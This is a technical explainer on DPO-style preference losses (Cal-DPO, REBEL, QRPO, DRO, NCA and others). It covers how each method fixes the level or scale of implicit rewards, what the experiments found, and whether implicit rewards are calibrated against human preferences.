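| Policy with the lowest squared error | 0.714 | 0.286 | 1 |
| Policy with the lowest idealized Cal-DPO loss | 0.718 | 0.282 | 1 |
| Policy with the lowest training loss | 0.751 | 0.249 | 1 |

The squared error is lowest at a different policy from RLHF's, so adding it to the loss moves the minimum. The training loss has its minimum on the opposite side of RLHF's policy from the squared error's minimum, because the loss's preference term treats the better response as certain to win.

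The conflict grows as β shrinks. With the same rewards and β = 0.1, RLHF's optimal policy gives the worse response a probability of 0.0045%, while the squared error is lowest when that probability is about 0.33%.

Subtracting β ln Z(x) from every reward would fix the theory. In the example, the rewards would become 0.38 and −0.62, and both parts of the idealized loss would be lowest at the optimal policy. But nobody can calculate Z(x) exactly for a real language model.

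The problem is less severe in training, because only the labelled responses have targets and the probabilities of the other responses can adjust to make the total 1. In the earlier example with three responses, whose reference probabilities were 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, targets of 0.5 and −0.5 require probabilities of 0.33 and 0.12 for the labelled pair, which leaves 0.55 for the unseen response. The policy would then meet the paper's definition on the data, but meeting it wouldn't show whether the unseen response's implicit reward was right.

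### Can a response reach its target?

The targets depend strongly on β. According to the appendix, the experiments used β = 0.001, which gives chosen responses a target log-ratio of 500 nats. A probability can't exceed 1, so a response's log-ratio can't exceed −ln π_ref, and any response with a reference log-probability above −500 can't reach the target. A response at −247, for example, can gain at most 247 nats. The target for rejected responses, −500 nats, is always possible in principle, but reaching it means dividing the probability by about 10²¹⁷.

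The next table covers the five values of β in the paper's search. The calculations are again not in the paper. The pull is how steeply the squared error changes with a response's log-ratio at the start of training, when both log-ratios are 0.

| β | Target for chosen response, in nats | Pull of its squared error | Total loss at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 10 | 50.7 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 100 | 5,001 |
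| 0.003 | 167 | 333 | 55,556 |
| 0.002 | 250 | 500 | 125,001 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 1,000 | 500,001 |

The gradient of the DPO term has magnitude 0.5 at the start and never exceeds 1. With β = 0.001, the gradient of the squared error is initially 2,000 times as large, so the DPO term has almost no influence. Asadi and colleagues point out that a similar method, SPPO, is Cal-DPO without the DPO term. At such a small β, the two methods should behave almost identically.

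Cal-DPO's targets can still help when they are out of reach. At first, the squared errors push the chosen response up and the rejected one down equally hard, as DPO does, so the chosen response can still lose probability through the weights that the two responses share. As both log-ratios fall, the upward push strengthens because the chosen response gets further from its target, and the downward push weakens because the rejected response gets closer to its own. Eventually the chosen response starts to recover.

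A large target delays this recovery. In an earlier example, the gradients of the two log-probabilities had lengths of 1 and 2 and a dot product of 1.6. If these gradients stayed fixed and only the squared-error terms were used, the chosen response's log-probability would fall by about 0.3 nats before recovering with β = 0.1, and by about 27 nats with β = 0.001. Real gradients change during training, so these figures only illustrate how the protection depends on β.

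It isn't clear which of these cases applies to the published results. Xiao and colleagues give β = 0.001 for the experiments in one part of the appendix, but in another they say they searched over all five values, and they don't report which one they chose for each task. They found that a small β usually worked better and that a large one kept the policy too close to the reference. The best-performing values may therefore have the least attainable targets.

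### What the 2024 experiments found

The main experiment used Zephyr-7b-sft, a 7-billion-parameter model, trained on UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts. The table gives scores in percent on four benchmarks. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, mostly about format. GSM8K contains school-level mathematics problems, MATH contains competition problems, and ARC contains school science questions.

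| Method | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.2 | 28.1 | 2.0 | 58.3 |
| DPO | 10.5 | 21.8 | 1.4 | 61.3 |
| IPO | 11.5 | 27.1 | 1.3 | 60.8 |
| SLiC | 12.5 | 33.7 | 1.4 | 55.4 |
| CPO | 13.3 | 33.1 | 2.2 | 57.0 |
| Cal-DPO | 21.7 | 34.9 | 2.4 | 63.2 |

Cal-DPO had the best score on all four, and it led by less than one point on three other benchmarks. Its largest gain over DPO was on GSM8K, where DPO lowered the original model's score by 6 points and Cal-DPO raised it by 7.

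But that gain may not require fixing the level of the rewards. SLiC's loss, as the paper defines it, depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, like DPO's, but it stops pushing the difference up once it is large enough. SLiC came within 1.1 points of Cal-DPO on GSM8K. With 1,319 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so Cal-DPO's lead could be due to chance. CPO, which also rewards a high probability for the chosen response, came within 2 points. Cal-DPO was far ahead of every other method only on IFEval.

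For summaries of Reddit posts and for dialogue, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, and GPT-4 compared its responses with the chosen responses in the data.

| Method | Summaries: wins against chosen response | Dialogue: wins against chosen response |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| CPO | 58.9% | 63.4% |
| Cal-DPO | 59.4% | 64.6% |

Cal-DPO won 75.6% of summary comparisons and 73.5% of dialogue comparisons against the model before preference training, while DPO won 71.2% and 69.3%. Some of DPO's sample outputs in the appendix are very bad. One summary ends in a long run of the word "cough", and several dialogue responses keep repeating themselves. The samples are meant to show Cal-DPO's advantage, so they may not be typical, but they suggest the DPO baseline may have been weak.

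A smaller test used GPT-2 Large to complete IMDb film reviews, with a reward from a classifier that scored how positive each review was. Average reward was 0.539 before preference training, 0.617 with DPO, 0.626 with PPO and 0.645 with Cal-DPO. DPOP, a variant of DPO that penalizes any fall in the chosen response's probability below its reference level, had the second-highest reward at 0.632. Cal-DPO's reviews also had the lowest perplexity, a sign of more fluent text.

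Xiao and colleagues also added the same squared errors to two other preference losses, SLiC and IPO. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the two log-ratios. The resulting methods, Cal-SLiC and Cal-IPO, both beat the originals on the dialogue data.

The tables give no error bars for these comparisons. Cal-DPO also makes two changes to ordinary DPO at once, dropping β from the preference term and adding the squared errors. The paper varies β, which moves the targets, but it doesn't test the squared errors alone, so the results don't show which change produced the gains.

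### Was the reward actually calibrated?

The paper doesn't report any calibration error, even by its own definition. Its evidence is that the chosen responses' average implicit reward kept rising and stayed above zero with Cal-DPO, while with DPO it fell below zero, which is the fall Cal-DPO was designed to prevent. The researchers plotted this for UltraFeedback and the Reddit summaries and report similar results for the other two datasets.

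A positive average is a much weaker condition than calibration. If every chosen response had a log-ratio of 20 and a target of 500, the plot would look like a success even though each response was 480 nats below its target.

The IMDb experiment could have tested directly whether the model's implicit rewards matched the true ones, because the classifier gives every review a known reward. The test would compare each review's log-ratio with its reward divided by β and report the average gap. Subtracting each prompt's average error first would separate errors in the overall level, which Z(x) makes unavoidable, from errors in the reward differences between responses. The higher average reward shows that the model wrote more positive reviews, but not that its implicit rewards matched the classifier's.

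### Later comparisons

Two later studies compared Cal-DPO with other methods. Asadi and colleagues also started from the Zephyr model and UltraFeedback, and compared Cal-DPO, SPPO and DPOP with their own method on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades. Their method scored highest. They also observed that the best model is often not the one that raises the chosen response's probability most, because some unseen responses may be better. If so, a fixed positive target for every chosen response is not always the right aim.

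*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 alternatives, using the same data and software, without proposing a method of its own. Li used each method to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on pairs of the model's own answers to GSM8K's training problems, in five runs with different random seeds.

| Method | GSM8K accuracy | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
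| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.2% | 1.6 |

Cal-DPO's lead of 2.4 points had a p-value of 0.093, but Li required a p-value below 0.0026 because the study made 19 comparisons. No alternative was significantly better than DPO, and the study concludes that practitioners can safely use plain DPO.

The reported standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.5 to 5.3 points for Cal-DPO's advantage. The improvement could still be useful, but a gain as large as the 13 points in the original paper looks unlikely in this setting. However, DPO raised GSM8K accuracy here, whereas it lowered it in the original experiment, and Cal-DPO may help less where DPO does no harm. Li also found that the ranking of methods changed between small and larger models, and tested Cal-DPO only on the small one.

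Preventing the fall in the chosen response's probability doesn't prevent every kind of damage either. In Yuan's experiment, a different extra term kept the chosen responses' implicit reward almost flat, yet the model still did worse on tasks outside the preference data. Yuan notes that the flat reward doesn't refute Xiao and colleagues' concern about the fall, since the extra term may have prevented it.

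Li's training records also give a rough idea of how close Cal-DPO's log-ratios came to their targets. Its loss ended between 10 and 45, which Li describes as pathological. Li doesn't list Cal-DPO's β, but DPO's was 0.1. With that value, Cal-DPO's loss starts at 50.7, so ending between 10 and 45 would be normal progress. If both responses were equally far from their targets of 5 and −5, a loss of 45 would mean log-ratios of about ±0.3, and a loss of 10 would mean about ±2.8. With β = 0.001, the loss would have started at 500,001, and a final loss of 45 would put the log-ratios within about 5 nats of ±500.

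## What other ways are there to fix the level or scale of an implicit reward?

Cal-DPO gives responses fixed targets and ignores ln Z(x), the offset between a policy's log-ratios and its rewards. Other methods cancel the offset, estimate it, or limit the probabilities in some other way.

In the earlier three-response example, policies A and B have the same DPO loss, although A raises the chosen response's probability to 0.5 and B lowers it to 0.1. A loss that fixes the level must give the two policies different values, so we can use them to test these methods.

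### Regressing reward differences

DPO learns only which response won. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, use numerical rewards to specify how far apart two responses should be. Writing s₁ and s₂ for the log-ratios of two responses to the same prompt, the loss is

(β(s₁ − s₂) − (r₁ − r₂))².

As in DPO, β ln Z(x) cancels, but REBEL also sets a specific target for the gap between the two implicit rewards, which fixes their scale but not their level. In the example, the chosen and rejected responses have rewards of 2.30 and 0, and with β = 1 the REBEL loss is 0 for both policies. The probabilities would determine the level only if the policy matched the reward differences between all responses, including the unseen one.

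In each round, REBEL generates new responses and uses the latest policy as the reference. To isolate the effect of numerical rewards, Gao and colleagues also ran DPO in rounds, turning the same reward model's scores into win/loss labels. GPT-4 preferred the resulting 2.8-billion-parameter model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 63.1% of the time, compared with 70.2% for REBEL and 67.4% for PPO.

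### Subtracting the offset

For the optimal policy, β times the log-ratio equals r(x, y) − β ln Z(x). If Z(x) were known, a model could learn from single responses by minimizing the squared difference between the two sides of this equation. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) calls r(x, y) − β ln Z(x) the "calibrated target". In the example, the offset is ln 4, or 1.39.

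| | Chosen | Rejected | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 2.30 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Target log-ratio (reward − 1.39) | 0.92 | −1.39 | −0.29 |
| Reference probability | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Probability that meets the target | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Policy B's log-ratio | −0.69 | −3.00 | 0.39 |

The three probabilities add up to 1 and are the same as policy A's. Policy B misses the targets for the chosen and rejected responses by 1.61 each. Adding 5 to all three rewards would also add 5 to the offset and leave the targets unchanged, so the method works even if the rewards include an arbitrary constant.

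### Estimating the offset from samples

Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses, so one can estimate it by sampling. The values of exp(r/β) in the example are 10, 1 and 3. Five samples that exactly match the reference policy's probabilities give (10 + 1 + 3 + 3 + 3)/5 = 4. But a third of the time, five samples miss the best response, and the estimate is then at most 3.

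Rare high rewards matter even more when β is small. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that with normally distributed rewards and β = 0.1, a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples.

The offset is easier to estimate when rewards are right-or-wrong, as long as the reference policy sometimes finds the right answer. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, estimate it from eight sampled answers to each mathematics problem, then train on one new answer at a time. Their method, A\*-PO, trained a 7-billion-parameter model in 11 hours, compared with about 20 for PPO and GRPO, and was at least as accurate on all four tests.

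However, A\*-PO doesn't recover the correct level, because it estimates the offset with β = 0.5 but trains with β = 0.001. Suppose two of the eight samples are right. If β were 0.001 in both steps, right answers would have a target log-ratio of 1.39 nats. Reaching that target would make them four times as likely as under the reference policy, so the policy would always be right. With the offset estimated at β = 0.5, their target is 523 nats, which they can't all reach. A\*-PO's good results therefore don't depend on matching the targets.

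Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K1.5 and K2 models with a cruder offset, the average reward. In the example this is 1.12 instead of 1.39, so each target is 0.27 too high and the matching probabilities would add up to 1.31. Since probabilities must add up to 1, the policy can't match every target. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the resulting policy is the same as if training had included a second penalty on large changes in probability. This penalty is strongest when the average reward is low.

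The correct offset approaches the average reward as β grows. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) points out that the sample estimate of the offset moves towards the highest sampled reward as β approaches 0. Xu and colleagues found that training with a noisy estimate of Z was highly unstable and could collapse, while training with the average reward stayed stable. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the average reward averaged up to 19.6%, compared with 13.8% for GRPO.

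### Learning the offset

Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), which Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, trains a second network to predict the offset V(x) for each prompt. Both networks minimize

½(r(x, y) − V(x) − β ln(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)))².

Each data point can be a single response with a numerical score, such as 1 for a thumbs-up. Richemond and colleagues prove that if the data cover every response that the reference policy could give, the loss has a unique minimum, at the optimal policy and V(x) = β ln Z(x).

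The example shows why coverage matters. If the data contain only the chosen and rejected responses, policy B also has a loss of 0, with V = 3.00 instead of 1.39. Scoring the unseen response too rules out policy B, which would need an offset of 0.70 for that response instead of 3.00. With only one scored response per prompt, V(x) could equal that response's reward, and the policy wouldn't have to change. In practice, DRO must rely on the network to generalize across prompts.

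Richemond and colleagues tested DRO on UltraFeedback with T5 models of 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The language model PaLM 2 chose DRO's responses over those of KTO, another method that trains on single responses, 63.4% of the time for the smaller model and 57.5% for the larger. The experiments didn't include DPO, and the paper acknowledges that they cover few tasks and only small models.

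### Making the offset known in advance

Matrenok and colleagues avoid estimating Z by changing the reward. Their method, QRPO, replaces each reward with its quantile q, the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. If ties are rare, the quantiles of those responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original rewards looked like. The partition function is then the same for every prompt:

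Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

With β = 0.1, ln Z is 7.70 and the target log-ratio is 10q − 7.70. A response at the 90th percentile should become 3.7 times as likely, and one at the 77th percentile should stay about as likely as it was. A median response should become about a fifteenth as likely.

The highest possible target is about ln(1/β). With β = 0.001, this is 6.9 nats, while Cal-DPO's target for every chosen response is 500. Subtracting the correct offset therefore removes the impossible targets.

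The drawback is that the implicit reward matches only the rank of the original reward, not the reward itself. QRPO also needs a reward function and some sampled reference responses, between 1 and 20 per prompt in the experiments. With one reference response, the estimated quantile is always 0 or 1, so it shows only whether the training response scored at least as high as the reference response, much like a preference label. In the next table, the QRPO models trained on the Magpie-Air dataset used one reference response per prompt, and those trained on UltraFeedback used three.

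The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4-Turbo's and adjusts for length. Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each method and selected the best on validation data.

| Method | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.7% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 38.8% |
| SimPO | 49.2% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 38.8% |
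| REBEL | 46.3% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 31.5% |
| QRPO | 50.6% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 38.8% |

QRPO's advantage over DPO ranges from zero to ten points. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests that a program passes, QRPO averaged 32.7% and DPO 30.2%. REBEL also uses numerical rewards, but it did no better than DPO in most of these comparisons. Its advantage in its own paper's experiments may depend on generating new responses during training.

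### Anchoring the probability of each response

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, turn the problem into classification of single responses. Suppose a response is equally likely to come from the optimal policy or from the reference policy. The logit of the probability that it came from the optimal policy is ln(π\*/π_ref), so a policy's log-ratio can serve as the classifier's output. For a preference pair, the resulting loss, called NCA, is

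−ln σ(βs_w) − ½ ln σ(−βs_w) − ½ ln σ(−βs_l),

where s_w and s_l are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. With β = 1, it is 1.07 for policy A and 1.33 for policy B. The terms for the chosen response are lowest at s_w = ln 2, when its probability has doubled. The rejected response has no such target, and the loss keeps pushing it down, though more and more weakly.

NCA can also use several responses with numerical rewards, which then determine the weights. With unlimited data and β = 1, the best log-ratio is the scaled reward minus ln Z(x), as in the offset methods. A smaller β scales up the targets, so with β = 0.01 the chosen response's target would be 69 nats.

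NCA raised the probability of chosen responses when training on pairs of responses to reasoning problems, while DPO lowered it. NCA raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's average score on eight reasoning, mathematics and coding tests from 24.5% to 35.7%, while DPO raised it to 25.5%. For the larger Mixtral 8×7B, NCA raised the average from 56.3% to 57.9%, while DPO lowered it to 50.1%.

Fixing the level made less difference in conversation. The same paper reports results for InfoNCA, which uses numerical rewards but leaves the level free. InfoNCA scored slightly higher than NCA on MT-Bench, 7.63 to 7.52. NCA won slightly more often in direct comparisons with DPO. The paper suggests that NCA suits reasoning better because good answers there are rare and the chosen response is often the correct one.

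A simpler anchor is to add −λ ln π(y_w | x) to a preference loss, as CPO does. This also distinguishes the two policies, since the term is 0.69λ for A and 2.30λ for B. But it sets no target, because its derivative with respect to ln π(y_w | x) is −λ at every probability. Its effect also depends on the gradients that the chosen and rejected responses share.

In the earlier example, the gradients have lengths of 1 and 2 and a dot product of 1.6. If the preference loss pushes both responses with a strength of 0.5, the chosen response gains probability when λ is above 0.3, but the rejected one gains too when λ is above 0.75. Chen and colleagues found in their 2026 gradient analysis that CPO often raised both probabilities.

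### Rebalancing the gradients

That analysis also led to reward calibration, a method that automatically adjusts the balance between the two pushes and can be added to DPO or another preference loss. At each step, it estimates the lengths of the two gradients and makes the ratio of the upward push to the downward push equal to the rejected gradient's length divided by the chosen one's.

In the example, this ratio is 2, while DPO's is 1. The wrapper multiplies the upward push by √2 and divides the downward push by √2. A small step then raises the chosen log-probability by 0.28 units instead of lowering it by 0.6, and lowers the rejected one by 0.57 units instead of 2.4. The gap between the two still grows, but more slowly.

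Reward calibration controls the direction the probabilities move, while their final level depends on the starting point and the length of training. Despite its name, the method doesn't match the rewards to anything. It leaves the value of the loss unchanged, so policies A and B still have the same DPO loss, and no reward counts as too high or too low. The guarantee also applies only to a small step on a single pair, whereas the real method smooths its estimates over many steps.

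The table shows average scores on six benchmarks, in percent.

| Model and loss | Without the wrapper | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 24.3 | 36.4 |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| Mistral-7B, CPO | 35.9 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 44.8 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CPO | 45.3 | 45.3 |

The wrapper's one large gain was on a run that had gone badly wrong without it. Without the wrapper, Mistral-7B trained with DPO scored at about the level of guessing on two multiple-choice tests, ARC and MMLU-Pro. That same run still scored a normal 37.6% on GSM8K, so it isn't clear how much of the recovery reflects a generally better model. The wrapper changed little when the original run had gone well.

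### A separate scale for each prompt

People may agree about some prompts and disagree about others, so the same reward gap can mean different things. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, give each prompt its own scale q(x). Their data also record how strongly the annotator preferred the winner, and stronger preferences get a larger margin m. With Δ for β(s_w − s_l), they test two losses:

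−ln σ(Δ/q(x) − m) and −ln σ((Δ − m)/q(x)).

If m is 2 and q(x) is 2, a gap of 4 meets the margin in the first loss, and a gap of 2 meets it in the second. In the second loss, q(x) changes only how sharply the loss responds to gaps on either side of the margin. Khorasani and colleagues compare the scale to a temperature because both divide a logit, but they use the scale during training and discard it afterwards. The offset cancels in both losses, so neither fixes the level.

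The scale can be impossible to determine. Without margins, doubling q(x) and every reward gap leaves the loss unchanged. Margins help only if they can't be written as differences between fixed numbers assigned to the responses. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and a beats c. Margins of 1, 1 and 2 are the differences between 2, 1 and 0, so the scale is still undetermined. If all three margins are 1, the scale can be determined, because no fixed numbers fit: the first two margins would require the third to be 2.

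Most prompts in the training data have only one pair, which is never enough to estimate a scale for that prompt. Khorasani and colleagues therefore train one network to predict the scale from features of the prompt, using five auxiliary policies, each trained without a different fifth of the prompts. The predicted scale may reflect those policies' errors as well as real disagreement between people.

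The best version, based on the second loss, won 68.0% and 65.3% of comparisons with DPO on two sets of prompts, according to a reward model. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 21.6%, compared with 16.4% for DPO. This version also divides each log-ratio by the length of the response, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the scale.

### What data each method needs

| Method | Data needed | Different losses for policies A and B? |
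|---|---|---|
| REBEL | Two responses with numerical rewards | No |
| A\*-PO | A reward function and sampled responses | Yes |
| DRO | Single responses with numerical rewards | Only if the unseen response also has a score |
| QRPO | Single responses, a reward function and reference samples | Yes |
| NCA | Pairs, or several responses with numerical rewards | Yes |
| Added likelihood term | Pairs | Yes |
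| Reward-calibration wrapper | Pairs | No |
| Per-prompt scales | Pairs with preference strengths | No |

A method trained only on preference pairs has to set the level of the implicit reward by convention. NCA's target of ln 2 and Cal-DPO's targets of ±1/(2β) come from the design of their losses, not from the comparisons in the data. Developers who have only pairs can first train a reward model on them and use its scores as numerical rewards. The scores contain an unknown constant for each prompt, but subtracting β ln Z(x) removes it. Any errors in the reward model's score differences remain.

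## Do implicit rewards predict how often people prefer a response?

Cal-DPO compares implicit rewards with fixed reward values. Another test compares them with people's choices, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of calibration. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two responses' rewards determines the probability that a person prefers the first. A model is calibrated in this sense if, for example, across all pairs where it gives one response a 70% chance of being preferred, people choose that response 70% of the time.

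### From log-ratios to preference probabilities

For implicit rewards, the preference probability is

σ(β(s₁ − s₂)),

where s₁ and s₂ are the log-ratios of the two responses. In the earlier example with policies A and B, the chosen response's log-ratio is 2.30 higher than the rejected one's. With β = 1, this gap means a preference probability of 91%, but with β = 0.1 it means only 56%. Both values of β favour the same response, so only votes can show which probability is right. If the favoured response wins 70% of votes on pairs with this gap, the right multiplier is 0.847/2.30, or 0.37.

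An analyst can fit this multiplier to votes on held-out pairs. This is temperature scaling, with a temperature of 1 divided by the multiplier. Adding an offset, as Platt scaling does, would be a mistake. If the model predicts that 70% of people prefer one response, swapping the two responses must change the prediction to 30%, and a nonzero offset would break this symmetry.

Some uses of implicit rewards don't need the right scale. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) selects training pairs by how far the chosen response's implicit reward exceeds the rejected one's. Its formula for the preference probability multiplies the reward by β, though the reward already includes β, so with β = 0.1 a log-ratio gap of 2.30 would give a probability of 51% instead of 56%. The extra β doesn't affect the selection, which keeps the roughly 10% of pairs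 with the smallest gaps. Models trained on these pairs beat models trained on the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases.

Qi and colleagues take a small gap to mean that the model is uncertain, with a preference probability near 50%. But their ranking puts negative gaps first. If the model assigns a higher implicit reward to the rejected response in more than 10% of pairs, the smallest 10% of gaps all come from such pairs, and the model's preference probabilities for them may be far from 50%.

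### Why the test can't detect a wrong level

Policies A and B both give the chosen response a preference probability of 91%, although A raises that response's probability and B halves it. If 91% of people prefer the chosen response, both policies pass the test. Adding a constant to both rewards never changes the result, so a policy can be perfectly calibrated on preferences and still lower the probability of chosen responses.

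A model can meet Cal-DPO's reward targets without having calibrated preference probabilities. The targets are 1/2 for the chosen response and −1/2 for the rejected one, so a model that met them all would give each training pair a preference probability of σ(1), or about 73%. These probabilities would be calibrated only if the chosen responses won 73% of new votes on average.

The level does matter when researchers combine several reward models. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, including methods that treat disagreement between models as uncertainty. If one model gives two responses rewards of 6 and 4 and another gives them −4 and −6, both predict the same preference, but their rewards for each response differ by 10. The comparison therefore uses a training penalty that keeps the rewards centred near zero.

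A real language model may also be unable to match the votes on every pair. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) notes that a model with a limited number of parameters can express only some reward functions. More data can't remove that limit, but a correction fitted after training could still make the probabilities right on average.

### One vote or many

One vote per pair is enough to check calibration on average. Suppose a model gives the favoured response a 70% chance of winning in each of 1,000 different pairs, and one person votes on each pair. The favoured response should win about 700 times, and any total from about 670 to 730 would be consistent with calibration.

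Despite this result, the errors on individual pairs could be large. If people split 90–10 on half of the pairs and 50–50 on the rest, the favoured response still wins 70% of the votes overall. Checking the probability for one pair requires many votes on that pair, and even 100 votes leave a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Being right on average and being right on each pair differ in the same way as a calibrated score and a scale-calibrated one.

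*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 method by Halpern and colleagues that trains several reward functions together so that their combined prediction matches the split in annotators' votes.

UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4's scores, so a model that is calibrated on them predicts GPT-4's choices. People may be much more divided about the same pairs.

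### How well implicit rewards order new pairs

Researchers have mostly measured the accuracy of implicit rewards, which is the share of new pairs in which the response labelled as better has the higher reward. They usually compare implicit rewards with those from an explicit reward model, a language model with an extra output layer that gives the reward directly. Both can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss.

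*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of DPO's implicit rewards with explicit reward models. The researchers trained three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, each time on one of three preference datasets, with β = 0.03 for DPO. They tested them on new pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of experiments on the training dataset's new pairs and in over 90% on the other datasets. Across five settings with unfamiliar data, the implicit rewards were 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst.

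The difference affected later training. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward to label new responses for two more rounds of DPO on a 2-billion-parameter model. The model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit rewards, but only to 11.1% with the implicit ones.

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin, Lin and colleagues investigated the cause. They trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback or on RewardMATH, a set of mathematics problems. They also evaluated the UltraFeedback models on test responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. The table shows average accuracy.

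| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | General conversation and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

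The implicit rewards did worst when the subject was familiar but the wording was new. After training on RewardMATH, they were hardly better than guessing on mathematics pairs from another benchmark. But they weren't worse in every unfamiliar setting. When models trained on UltraFeedback judged mathematics and code, the implicit rewards were 10 points more accurate.

Unlike Lin and colleagues, Razin and colleagues also found a large gap on new pairs from UltraFeedback itself. They attribute this gap to wording as well, because new responses to similar prompts often express similar content in different words.

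### Why wording matters so much

An explicit reward model computes its reward from the language model's internal representation of the whole response. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so raising the reward of one usually raises the reward of the others.

An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Raising the probability that a response starts with "Yes" can lower the probability that it starts with "Certainly", even though both could begin the same answer. Training can therefore lower the implicit reward of a response that means the same as the chosen one.

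Razin and colleagues demonstrated this with prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. The chosen responses expressed agreement and the rejected ones disagreement. Both explicit and implicit reward models ranked the original responses perfectly. When the researchers reworded the responses, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones ranked only about 2% correctly. Guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit rewards favoured disagreement in the new wording.

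They also considered a simple case where every response is a single token and training changes only the weights that turn internal representations into token logits. They proved that the reward gap between two tokens that don't appear in the training responses then never changes, so the implicit reward model's accuracy on them stays at 50%.

Another proposed explanation was that implicit reward models have a harder task because they must also learn to write good responses. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, which are hard to find but easy to check. The implicit models distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit models, yet they couldn't produce a single correct route. This is possible because the implicit reward measures the relative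 change in a response's probability, so making a response ten times as likely adds the same reward whether its probability started at one in a hundred or one in a trillion.

### Accuracy is not calibration

These accuracy figures don't measure whether the preference probabilities are calibrated. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves accuracy unchanged but raises a preference probability of 60% to 98%. A model that orders 75% of pairs correctly is overconfident by 20 points if it always assigns 95% to the response it ranks higher, while a model that orders only 65% correctly is calibrated if it always assigns 65%.

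Low accuracy can also reflect real disagreement between people. If they split 70–30 on every pair, even a perfect model would match only 70% of individual votes.

Razin and colleagues found that explicit models had larger reward gaps after dividing each model's gaps by the standard deviation of its rewards. They did this because they considered the scale arbitrary, but it removes the information needed to judge calibration.

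*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging reward models by their calibration, their accuracy on held-out pairs and the behaviour of the models trained with them, instead of treating the raw score as an absolute measure of value.

### How well calibrated are reward models?

Thies and colleagues measured the calibration of explicit reward models on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones. They converted the four rewards into probabilities that each response was the best, then calculated ECE with ten bins. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This relationship was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. They suggest that confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in the last two categories because one small error can ruin an answer.

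There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. The paper's formula divides each reward by the sum of all four, which fits Bradley–Terry training only if the rewards have already been exponentiated. The target is also whether a response is the correct one, so the results don't show how well the models predict the split in votes when people disagree. Thies and colleagues also prove that a ranking model can be calibrated on pairs without being calibrated on which of several items comes first.

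Few studies measure the preference calibration of implicit rewards. RewardUQ does so for a DPO-trained model whose implicit reward is averaged over 20 runs, each with different parts of the network randomly switched off. The researchers trained this model and three kinds of explicit reward model on UltraFeedback, then tested all four on RewardBench, an earlier version of the same benchmark. Every method had an ECE below 0.1 with base models of 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters.

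They scored each pair in both orders. If the preferred response always came first, every outcome would be a win, and a pair with a predicted preference probability of 30% could only make the model look underconfident. Scoring the reverse order also counts that pair as a loss with a predicted probability of 70%.

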